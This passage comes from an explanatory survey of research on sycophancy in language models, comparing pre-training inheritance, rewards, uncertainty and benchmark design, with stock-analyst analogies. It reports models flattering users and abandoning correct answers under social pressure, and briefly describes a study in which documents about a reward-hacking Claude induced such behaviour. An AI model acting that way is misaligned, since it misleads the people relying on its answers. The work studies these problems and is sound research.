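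A base model's training text may also include text that earlier assistants wrote or filtered. In the July study, only Qwen 2.5's base model gave up more correct answers than its assistant did. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pre-training text and to write some of it. The July paper mentions this as a possible reason but couldn't test it. If it is the reason, some of what this base model inherited came from models that had already been through post-training.

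### A direction that forms early in training

A tendency learned in pre-training should leave traces inside the model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released copies saved throughout pre-training. A model's internal activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is a particular pattern of change in those numbers.

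To find a direction for sycophancy, the researchers described a sycophantic character and one with the opposite trait, and had the model continue each text. A second model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set, and the direction is the difference between the two averages. They tested it by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activity as it writes. If the model's replies become more sycophantic, the direction is related to sycophancy.

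A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. It may have formed earlier, but the method can't detect it until a model can write coherent text. Directions from early copies still steered the finished assistant after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, although for the traits studied, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training, where 1 means identical. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results from its earliest available copy, 1.4% of the way through training.

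I think this is evidence about what a model can portray rather than how it normally behaves. To predict novels and office emails, a model has to represent flattery, just as it has to represent cruelty. The same method found a direction for "evil" just as early, but that doesn't mean base models are evil by default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how far steering changed the replies, not how often an unsteered model agrees with its user. They do show that post-training didn't need to build a representation of sycophancy from scratch.

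### Changing the training data

The most direct test of the inheritance view is to change the training text and see whether agreement changes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training pretrained Anthropic models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a Claude that exploits flaws in its reward, and the other described a Claude that never does. The documents discussed this behaviour without giving examples of it.

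After a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the first set had made the model more likely to adopt a user's political views, and the second had made it less likely. Text can therefore move agreement in either direction without any reward for agreeing. However, the effect disappeared after supervised training on Anthropic's production data and was much weaker after other realistic kinds of post-training. The experiment also used a very large amount of text, about 92 million tokens (word fragments) in one set and 150 million in the other. And it tested whether a model takes on a character it has read about, which differs somewhat from picking up agreement from ordinary conversations.

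Filtering pre-training text is possible at scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the total, and trained models on 550 billion tokens of what remained. Its test questions were about whether an AI chooses aligned or misaligned actions. A similar study of sycophancy would remove conversations in which people go along with each other and train a model from scratch, which none of these studies did. The filtering would also be harder, because a list of blocked words can find text about AI but not text in which someone gives in.

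*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studies cognitive biases with a design that needs less compute. The researchers fine-tune each base model on several instruction datasets, using the same datasets for every model. If a model's biases stay the same when the instruction data changes, they come from pretraining. If they change with the data, they come from fine-tuning. Researchers could use the same method to study sycophancy.

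Fine-tuning on additional examples reduces agreement. Wei and colleagues trained instruction-tuned PaLM models on prompts in which a user's opinion had no connection to whether a claim was true. The models then repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions without a right answer. Before the extra training, most of the models rejected false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user gave no opinion but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them almost every time, while the smallest model accepted them all. The training worked best when the researchers left out claims the model couldn't judge on its own, since those examples could only teach it to guess.

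Yang and colleagues tried to identify which training data is responsible. They found a direction for sycophancy in each of three model families and measured how strongly different training texts activated it. Pre-training text scored lowest in every family. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for supervised fine-tuning, which used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference optimization. These scores are only correlations, and they may partly reflect tone, because the highest-scoring texts contained many words like "glad" and "pleased". But they suggest that example conversations matter more than ordinary web pages. Similarly, Huang and Cai (2026) found in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that OLMo-3 7B yielded much more to users once its developers mixed instruction data into the later part of pre-training.

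It may be impossible to trace the behaviour to particular training examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* studied a stage of OLMo-3's training that raised the rate at which the model gave up correct answers from 12% to 32%. Much of the data for this stage consisted of pairs of replies, in which a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model was far more sycophantic than the small one, but the preferred replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact.

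The researchers removed the 60,000 pairs that most closely matched the change in the model's internal activity, but sycophancy did not fall. The rate was 35% when they trained on only the pairs from the large and small models, and it dropped to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels. The model had inherited its agreeableness from another model, although training it only to imitate the preferred replies produced less than half of the increase.

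### The sincerely optimistic analyst

An analyst who learned the trade among optimists during a long rise in share prices might publish favourable forecasts and believe all of them. Ending bonuses for winning banking business would not change those forecasts. Similarly, if a developer removed every reward for agreement, the model would still agree as often as it had learned to from its training text.

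The word "sincere" fits the analyst better than the model, because an analyst has one opinion of a company, while a base model can continue a text as a flatterer or a contrarian, depending on what came before. Inheritance also explains deference better than it explains capitulation to an objection that gives no reasons. Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model they tested, but very little such capitulation.

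More importantly, incentives can spread even a sincere habit. Hong and Kubik's finding that optimistic analysts made better job moves suggests how brokerages could fill up with optimists, even if none of them had ever biased a forecast for money. Preference optimization can similarly make agreement more common in a model's replies, and an inherited habit of agreeing can increase the reward's effect. By the formula for weak optimization, a model that already agrees 30% of the time gains almost eleven times as much agreement from a given reward gap as one that agrees 2% of the time.

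Something like this may have happened in one of the models whose behaviour started the dispute. Sharma and colleagues followed a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant that Perez's team had also studied. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to accept users' wrong answers and to give favourable feedback on work they liked, but how often it repeated their mistakes showed no clear trend.

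## The view that models agree because they are unsure

Company profits are hard to forecast, so some of the optimism in analysts' forecasts may be honest error. Similarly, when a model is unsure of an answer, the user's opinion may be the only other evidence it has. On this view, much of what researchers count as sycophancy is either a mistake or a sensible response to uncertainty.

### Honest error among analysts

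Analysts tend to over-react to a run of good results. They predict fast long-term growth for companies whose earnings have recently grown fast, then lower those predictions as the growth slows. Friesen and Weller, in *Quantifying cognitive biases in analyst earnings forecasts*, also found strong evidence that analysts are overconfident about their own information and suffer from cognitive dissonance, roughly a reluctance to accept news that conflicts with a view they already hold. The same analysts were able to correct for bias in other people's forecasts.

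Forecasts can over-react to news without a psychological cause. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) describes a model in which a forecaster tries to minimize squared error using noisy data. Its forecasts can over-react or under-react, depending on how strongly the statistical method discounts the data.

Analysts' optimism is also greatest for companies that are hard to forecast. *Analyst Bias and Mispricing* (Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov, 2023) compared average forecasts with actual earnings for American companies between 1986 and 2016. Forecasts were 35% too high for the fifth of companies with the worst credit ratings and 5% too high for the fifth with the best. Doubt may leave more room for wishful thinking, but incentives could produce the same pattern. When public information predicts a company's earnings poorly, analysts need more help from its managers, and a favourable forecast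 may win that help. Grinblatt and colleagues favour the incentive explanation, partly because of a study that tried to separate incentives from overconfidence.

*Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) tests whether analysts give their private information the right weight. Suppose that the consensus forecast for a company is $1.00 a share, an analyst's private information points to $1.20, and the two are equally reliable. The best forecast is then $1.10. If the analyst publishes $1.16, the analyst has given the private information too much weight, and the forecast will be 6 cents too high on average. Researchers can't see the private estimate, but they can check whether the gap between an analyst's forecast and the consensus predicts the forecast's error. If analysts weighted their information correctly, the gap wouldn't predict the error.

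In about 1.4 million analyst forecasts from 1985 to 2001, every extra 10 cents above the consensus added about 7.5 cents to the amount by which the forecast overshot actual earnings. Forecasts below the consensus were still too high, by about 1.4 cents for every 10 cents below it. Chen and Jiang describe this as analysts over-weighting good news by 75% and under-weighting bad news by 14%.

If analysts exaggerate because past success has made them overconfident, their exaggeration should depend on their track record but not on their true ability. If they exaggerate on purpose, they know how good they are, and the less able should exaggerate more because they have less of a future reputation to protect. Chen and Jiang measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast moved the consensus towards the actual result. Exaggeration doesn't affect this measure because it changes the size of a forecast's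 departure from the consensus but not its direction. Among analysts with similar records, one at the 25th percentile of ability over-weighted good news 79% more than one at the 75th.

Analysts also weighted news more accurately as the earnings announcement approached, when investors are more likely to remember a mistake. This is weaker evidence for incentives, because uncertainty also shrinks as the announcement approaches. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives play the larger role, though they don't rule out cognitive bias. The ability result is more persuasive because the two explanations predict different results. Studies of uncertainty in models rarely test a prediction that distinguishes the explanations so clearly.

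### When a claim is strong enough to flip an answer

Suppose a model answers C when the user gives no opinion, and the user then suggests B. Write *p* for the model's probabilities before the suggestion and *q* for its probabilities afterwards. In these terms, Yao and colleagues' lead and push are

lead = log(*p*(C) / *p*(B))

push = log(*p*(C) / *p*(B)) − log(*q*(C) / *q*(B)).

The model can switch to B only if *q*(B) is at least as large as *q*(C), which makes the last logarithm zero or negative. The push must therefore be at least as large as the lead. A push of that size doesn't guarantee a switch to B, because a third option may overtake both.

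Suppose an unsure model gives C a 60% chance and B a 30% chance, while a firm model gives C 90% and B 3%. The odds of C against B are 2 to 1 in the unsure model and 30 to 1 in the firm one, or leads of 0.7 and 3.4 in natural logs. The user then says "I think the answer is B", which multiplies the odds of B against C by 4.5 in both models, a push of 1.5. The unsure model now favours B by 2.25 to 1 and switches its answer, while the firm model still favours C by about 6.7 to 1.

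Multiplying the odds by 4.5 may even be the right response. By Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply the odds of B over C by the chance that the user suggests B if B is right, divided by the chance that the user suggests B if C is right. If users name the right answer to 60% of four-option questions and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three options, they suggest B 60% of the time when B is right and 13.3% of the time when C is right, a ratio of 4.5. A rational listener who began with the unsure model's probabilities would also have switched to B. The switch looks like a fault because the researcher made the user wrong every time.

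Yao and colleagues found that real models behave somewhat like this example. Within a model, the push from "I think the answer is X" differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead was several times larger for firmly held ones. Flip rates therefore depended mostly on the lead. A large lead also makes a model less likely to drop a wrong answer when the user is right, so a low flip rate isn't always a good sign.

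But part of the shift toward the user's answer does not come from weighing evidence. A rational listener would ignore the sentence "One of the listed options is B" because it gives no reason to choose B. Yet in every model, it raised the probability of B by a third to three quarters as much as a user insisting that the answer was B.

### Lead and push in 56 models

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured lead and push in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the true answer and one plausible false answer. The researchers kept only questions on which the model favoured the truth without pressure, then added 13 kinds of social framing. Eight of these endorsed the false answer, and the other five endorsed neither answer, as when the user mentioned being a professor.

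An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers. When users stated their own belief, the rate rose from 17% if they were very unsure to 47% if they were very sure. The five framings without an endorsement each flipped less than 1%. A sensible listener might also respond to claims this way, giving more weight to confident or expert ones. However, a random person's endorsement flipped 46% of answers and a majority's only 21%, which is hard to justify as a use of evidence. An offer of money for the false answer flipped 33%, although a bribe is no evidence that an answer is true.

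De Marez and colleagues then compared 23 base models with the finished assistants built from them. They call the difference instruction tuning, but it includes each developer's whole post-training process. On the same questions, the flip rate was 23.3% for base models and 16.3% for assistants.

The assistants were harder to flip than the base models almost entirely because they started with larger leads. The median gain in lead was 10.75 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by more than 40,000. In raw terms, pressure moved the assistants slightly further than the base models, but the assistants' leads also vary over a much wider range. After adjusting for this, there was no reliable difference in how far pressure moved the two groups. The comparison rests on only 87 distinct questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other subjects.

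The benefit of post-training depended on model size. The assistant held up better than its base model in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In the smallest models, post-training seems to have increased the effect of pressure but raised the lead only modestly. Among both assistants and base models, larger models had larger leads, but pressure moved larger assistants less and larger base models slightly more.

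De Marez and colleagues point out that training models to be less overconfident could shrink the leads that now protect correct answers. This could make a model easier to flip even as its stated confidence became more accurate. They haven't tested whether this happens.

### Switching when certain and when uncertain

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, introduced MUSE, a test that estimates uncertainty by asking a model the same question many times. They put ten-option questions to seven assistants, asking each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. They summarized the spread of answers by its entropy,

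*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of samples that chose a given option. Identical answers have an entropy of zero, an even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even split among four has 2 bits.

The researchers then reduced each question to four options, including the correct one, and let the model choose. They then offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. The switch rate is the share of original answers, whether right or wrong, that the model abandoned. The table gives the averages for the seven models.

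| Subject | All questions | Identical samples (*H* = 0) | Mixed samples (*H* > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertain answers were easier to overturn in all four subjects. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where the model switched 7% of the time when its samples were identical and 77% when they were mixed. OLMo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time on business questions in either case. Models also switched more when the new option was a wrong answer they had often chosen in the sampling stage, and they generally switched more when the prompt said an expert supported the new option.

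Even so, by this accounting uncertainty explains little of the total switching. If models had switched on every economics question at the rate they did when their samples were identical, the average would have been 10.1% instead of 12.6%. The difference in the other subjects is also two or three percentage points. Most models gave mixed samples on a minority of questions, so even a high switch rate on those questions adds little to the average. Guo and colleagues call the remaining switching "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training.

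### Does yielding under certainty come from training?

A model can give the same answer 100 times without being certain of it. If it has a 1% chance of choosing the alternative each time, it will still give 100 identical answers with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and 50 identical answers with probability 61%. Its preferred answer has a lead of about 4.6 in log-odds, compared with about 13.8 for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the alternative. Sampling may well record zero entropy for both models, but a push of 5 can flip only the one with the smaller lead. Post-training alone increased the leads that De Marez and colleagues measured by more than ten points, so 100 samples miss much of the variation in firmness.

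MUSE also measures certainty and switching on different sets of options. A model may pick the same wrong answer from the ten options every time, and so count as certain. The shorter question includes only three of the nine wrong options, drawn at random, so the model's answer is missing two times out of three. The model must then choose an option it had never picked before, and the fifth option may be its original answer. If the model switches to that option, it is returning to its original answer, but MUSE counts the switch as pure sycophancy. Restricting the analysis to questions where the model chose the same answer in both steps would remove this problem.

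Even a model with an enormous lead could switch for several reasons. In the main experiment, the follow-up message asked the model to consider an alternative and re-evaluate the question, without saying what the user believed. A model might treat this as an instruction, or as a hint that its answer was wrong, since people seldom ask anyone to reconsider a correct answer. It could have learned either response from ordinary text, example conversations or rewards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that separating out the effect of training would require testing base models, which they did not do.

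Yao and colleagues tested base models as well as assistants, and found that most of the assistants gave up confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones when a user suggested a different answer in conversation. Uncertainty can't explain that pattern. It points to post-training, but doesn't show which part is responsible.

A switch rate that rises with uncertainty shows which answers are easiest to overturn, but not why the model gives them up. Guo and colleagues argue that if alignment training caused all the yielding, the switch rate wouldn't depend on uncertainty. But any fixed amount of pressure to agree will overturn answers the model slightly prefers before those it strongly prefers, whether the pressure comes from a reward, a habit in the training text or a sensible respect for the user's knowledge.

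### How far should an opinion move a model?

To call a push reasonable, researchers need some standard for how much weight an opinion deserves. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, take theirs from Bayes' rule. They used questions that involve judgement or incomplete information, such as how a conversation will end or whether an action is moral. They asked each model how probable an outcome X was, then how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule combines these answers into the probability that the model should give X once it learns E:

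*P*(X | E) = *P*(E | X) *P*(X) / [*P*(E | X) *P*(X) + *P*(E | not X) *P*(not X)].

For example, suppose a model assigns X a 50% probability, and assigns E a 60% probability if X is true and 30% if X is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of X given E is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%. If the model instead outputs 75%, it has over-reacted to the evidence relative to its own probabilities.

The researchers then repeated the question, adding either that a named stranger believed X or that the user did. A stranger's opinion may carry information too, so they treat only the extra shift for the user as a sign of sycophancy. All six models shifted further for the user. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would take a model from 50% to 52%, to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, which would take it from 50% to 76%. GPT-4o mini shifted about four fifths as far for a stranger as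 for the user, so a test without that comparison would have greatly overstated its deference to the user.

The comparison assumes that a user's opinion deserves no more weight than a stranger's. Users often know more about their own circumstances, and in those cases some extra weight is justified. But Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning a stranger's opinion may hint at the user's own. If so, the stranger condition already includes some sycophancy, and the measured difference understates it.

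Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the user's opinion moved each model further from its Bayesian answer. Across all questions, the opinion had no consistent effect, increasing the error in some models and reducing it in others. When a model had over-reacted to the evidence, moving further in the same direction necessarily increased the error. When it had under-reacted, the user's opinion usually brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, which the researchers describe as being right for the wrong reason.

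This part of the test can't show how much a model should defer, because the Bayesian answer takes account of E but gives the user's opinion no weight. The results also depend on how researchers ask for the probabilities. When they asked a model how many times out of ten it would say that X was true, the average error before anyone gave an opinion was 0.43, compared with 0.31 when they asked for a probability directly.

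Atwell and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on probabilities that closely followed Bayes' rule, using the same target whether or not anyone had given an opinion. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger rose from close to zero to 0.66. The model still moved towards opinions given without reasons, but it now moved almost as far towards a stranger's as towards the user's.

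## The view that tests create much of the measured agreement

A model that is unsure of an answer may change it even if the user expresses no doubt. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting any question right each time someone asks it (these figures are invented). A researcher asks it 1,000 questions once each and keeps the 600 it got right. The user then objects to all 600 answers, and the model switches to a wrong answer on 300 of them, so the researcher reports a flip rate of 50%.

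If the researcher had asked those 600 questions again without an objection, the model would still have changed 240 of its correct answers, or 40%. The objection therefore accounts for only 10 of the 50 percentage points. The other 40 come from how the researcher chose the questions. The 600 include many that the model got right by luck, and it won't be as lucky the second time.

On this view, much of the sycophancy in published results depends on how researchers design the test. The result can change with the questions they keep, the wording of the user's objection, the required answer format, and the judge who scores the answer.

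### Changes that happen without pressure

Many studies count changed answers without subtracting those that would have changed anyway. For example, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures yielding only on questions that the model first answered correctly, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) counts any change of answer after the user objects.

A researcher can't fix this afterwards by looking up the model's accuracy. Suppose the model always knows half of the questions and has a 20% chance on each of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but it would change only 13% of its correct answers when asked again. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer on a given question, the expected share of changes among first-time correct answers is

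1 − mean(*p*²) / mean(*p*),

which depends on how *p* varies between questions as well as on its average. The only reliable way to find the baseline is to ask again without the pressure.

Multiple-choice tests can make random variation in a model's answers look like a bias towards certain positions. Models often change their answers when someone reorders the options, but *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that closed commercial models changed their answers about as often when asked the same question again in the same order. Reordering clearly led to more changes for only one of them, GPT-6 Luna.

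The invented example exaggerates the problem by treating the second answer as independent of the first. In a real conversation, the model can see its first answer and usually keeps it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often models changed their answers when nobody objected. On the hardest arithmetic problems, three models changed at most 1.1% of their answers, compared with the 27% to 41% expected if the answers were independent. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, changed up to 26%. A flip rate of 30% after an objection would therefore be much weaker evidence of sycophancy for Haiku than for the other three.

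### Naming an answer

The SycEval benchmark compares objections that users raise after the model has answered with objections that come with the question itself. On mathematics problems, SycEval reported sycophancy of 56.5% for the later objections and 61.8% for the earlier ones, and attributed the gap to timing. It found no significant gap on medical questions.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied misleading hints, noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that SycEval's early and late objections differed in more than timing. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the early objections named an answer and the late ones did not. The mildest late objection, for example, is "I think you are wrong are you sure?" An early objection has to name an answer because the model hasn't yet given one to object to.

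The researchers added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Comparing it with the original late objection shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early objection shows the effect of timing. They measured the follow rate, the share of sampled answers that match what the user asserted, whether or not the user was right.

| Model and type of question | Effect of naming an answer (points) | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named both times (points) |
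|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five conditions, early objections were less effective than late ones, the opposite of SycEval's result. SycEval's comparison mixed the effect of timing with the effect of naming. In the free-form test of Llama, its design would have shown early objections raising the follow rate by 12.4 points, which is the sum of a 26.8-point increase from naming and a 14.4-point decrease from timing.

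In the same test, the effect of naming an answer was 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest levels of pressure. As expected, adding an answer made no significant difference at the two strongest levels, where SycEval's late objections already name one.

Naming an answer is bound to raise the follow rate somewhat, because a model can match an unnamed answer only by chance. The follow rate also includes both good and bad changes. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B did not give up more correct answers when the user named a wrong one (2.0% when no answer was named, 1.0% when one was). When the user named the right answer, the share of mistakes it corrected rose from 14% to 42%. The whole effect of naming an answer therefore came from cases where the user was right, which few people would call sycophancy.

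Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar pattern with 200 trivia questions, of which Qwen2.5-7B initially got 119 right and 81 wrong. The model corrected 12 of its mistakes after an objection that named no answer, and 57 when simply told the right answer. But it abandoned almost as many correct answers after an objection that named no answer (71) as after one that named a plausible wrong answer (77). Naming an answer affects which answer a model switches to more than whether it abandons a correct one.

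The audit tested open models with at most 8 billion parameters, while SycEval tested commercial ones, so the audit can't show how much of SycEval's published gap came from naming. But the flaw is in SycEval's prompts, which are the same for every model.

### The form of the reply

Automatic grading requires telling the model how to reply, for example with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, the move made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The two instructions differed slightly in wording, and the difference between the models is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In a cleaner free-form version, the researchers moved SycEval's own instruction without changing its wording. Llama 3.1 8B then followed the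 user 5.1 points less often, and Qwen3-4B's behaviour did not change.

The length of the reply can matter even more. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and recorded their first answers without letting them reason. The user then objected without giving a reason, and each model could write a limited number of tokens before giving its final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

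Let *a* be the model's first accuracy, *k* the share of correct answers it gives up and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The objection changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so with long replies its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. With short replies, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The formula implies that an objection raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% in the long-reply case. The same rates of yielding and correcting would lower the accuracy of a model that initially got 80% of the questions right.

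OLMo-2 7B is the most extreme case. When it had to give its final answer letter immediately, it never changed an answer, so a benchmark that used only this format would have scored it as perfectly resistant. When it could write a full reply, it gave up 19.7% of its correct answers and began 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right".

Lee concludes that short replies mainly hide self-correction. However, the experiment had no matched control in which the model reasoned at length without an objection. The model reasoned only for its second answers, so the reasoning might have corrected many mistakes even if the user had said nothing.

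The measured rate of agreement also depends on the counting rule. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a multiple-choice question as sycophantic if at least one wrong opinion from the user flips the answer. If each of three wrong opinions had an independent 20% chance of flipping the answer, this rule would give a rate of 49%. The study reports no rate for free-form trivia questions, where the researchers searched for a wrong answer the model would accept instead of choosing one in advance.

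### Eleven models under two kinds of pressure

Huang and Zhang built a test called SycoLens to vary several of these choices within one design. They ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most replays used one of 240 short accounts of everyday actions, and the model had to call the action morally wrong or acceptable.

Each replay contains the question, an answer the model has already given, and a request to state a final answer. In the test version, the user adds one line before that request, and the matched control leaves it out. The line's effect is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

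Some lines stated an opinion, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Others disputed the answer without stating one, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The two kinds of pressure affected different models.

| Model | Effect of the stated opinion (points) | Effect of the dispute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
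| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 4.6 rank in opposite order in the two columns. Across ten models, the average correlation between rankings under opinions and rankings under disputes was −0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings within each kind of pressure agreed well, with average correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for polite disputes, so random noise doesn't explain the mismatch. The mismatch also appeared with new wordings and 80 new accounts. These results support the distinction between deference and capitulation, which a single flip rate hides.

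Two models showed little or no effect. Claude Opus 5 showed none, even on the accounts where its own answers varied most, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 2 of 24,000 replays. This doesn't necessarily make them better advisers, because there is no agreed truth about moral judgements to check their answers against.

The choice of questions also had a large effect. Before applying pressure, the researchers asked for each verdict 21 times to see how settled it was. They treated an account as a close call if the model gave its less common verdict at least four times. The stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on close calls than on accounts where all 21 verdicts agreed. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten close calls and 17.5 points on the settled accounts. The same model could score almost anywhere between those two figures, depending on a benchmark's mix of questions.

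Uncertainty explained only part of the effect. In the three models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from settled accounts, because there were so many of them. The close calls also included something like the lucky answers in the invented example. When the researchers replayed a verdict that a model rarely gave, almost any line from the user moved the model back towards its usual one. A test that counted these changes as deference would mostly be measuring the model's return to its usual answer.

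With yes-or-no questions, Haiku's response to the dispute fell from 21.7 points to 4.2, and the rankings under opinions and disputes became more similar. But pressure also made models say "no" more often. The researchers asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and a consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one. When a user was certain of the opposite view, the sum of Sonnet 4.6's two "yes" rates fell by 26 points. If a benchmark asked only one of the two questions, part of this shift would look like a change of verdict.

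On arithmetic problems, which have a correct answer, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku changed their answers for very different reasons. Under pressure, Sonnet often redid the calculation. It showed its work in 15% of replies without pressure and in at least 70% under most of the polite objections, and the great majority of those reworked answers were correct. Haiku tended to switch without recalculating, and a stated opinion made it give up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from the cases where Haiku gave in.

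### Conversations and instructions

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims without asking for a final verdict. It varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim and used other language models to estimate how much support each prompt and reply expressed. A score of 20 means the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief, in log-odds, and zero means the user's belief makes no difference.

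In ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 28. Every model scored higher when the user instead gave it a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a public notice. Fable 5 rose to 19, GPT-5.6 Sol to 18 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Following an instruction isn't always sycophantic, so the researchers used only tasks where it clearly mattered whether the claim was true. A test that used only conversation would have missed nearly all of Fable 5's deference.

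The scores also depended on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from GPT-5.4-mini than on those from Gemini 3 Flash. That difference is large, given that the leading models' scores range from 1 to 28, but the order of the models hardly changed.

### Checking scores against people

Sycophancy is supposed to mean seeking someone's approval, but researchers seldom ask people whether a reply seems sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the main ways of measuring it and found no study that recorded how people perceived the replies. They recommend calling results from these methods "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless researchers have checked them against people's perceptions. They also point out that asking a model "Are you sure?" is hard to distinguish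 from an ordinary test of whether its answers are stable.

This criticism is weaker for multiple-choice questions. A program can read the chosen letter without a judge, and giving up a correct answer for no good reason is a fault whether or not anyone sees it as flattery. The criticism matters much more for advice and feedback, where another language model usually assigns the score. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that four such judges rated replies very consistently, but they could agree and still all miss the same problems.

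Checks against human judgement are often small. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about models' long-term memory of their users, compared its sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 replies. The judge gave the same score as the human label on 27 replies and was within one point on 42. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) introduces a new measure of sycophancy but leaves comparing it with users' perceptions to future work.

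An automated judge may also assess some models more accurately than others. When *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared human and automated scores for relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash judged GPT-5 Mini's replies more accurately than its own. This difference in accuracy could change which model looks more sycophantic.

Other recent checks are more encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate flattery and agreement in 10,019 conversations, and its ratings closely tracked human ratings on a sample of them. *FIGS* (2026) tests longer conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its judge scored 0.63 against human labels on new conversations, while people scored 0.60 against each other.

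Such comparisons can make the judge look more accurate than it is if they use a combined human label, because combining several people's labels removes some individual errors. Botas and colleagues avoided this by comparing both the judges and a single person with the consensus of the remaining raters. For how much support a reply expressed, the automated judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with that consensus, compared with 0.51 for a single person's ratings. The choice of judge still affected the size of the scores. On tasks, GPT-5.4-mini alone scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone did.

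In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 participants to read conversations and rate the chatbot, then looked for statements that tended to receive similar ratings. The resulting eight-item scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three. But the researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed had rated excitement as slightly non-sycophantic. Checking a score against people's judgements will not settle what it measures if ordinary readers and specialists count different behaviours as sycophantic.

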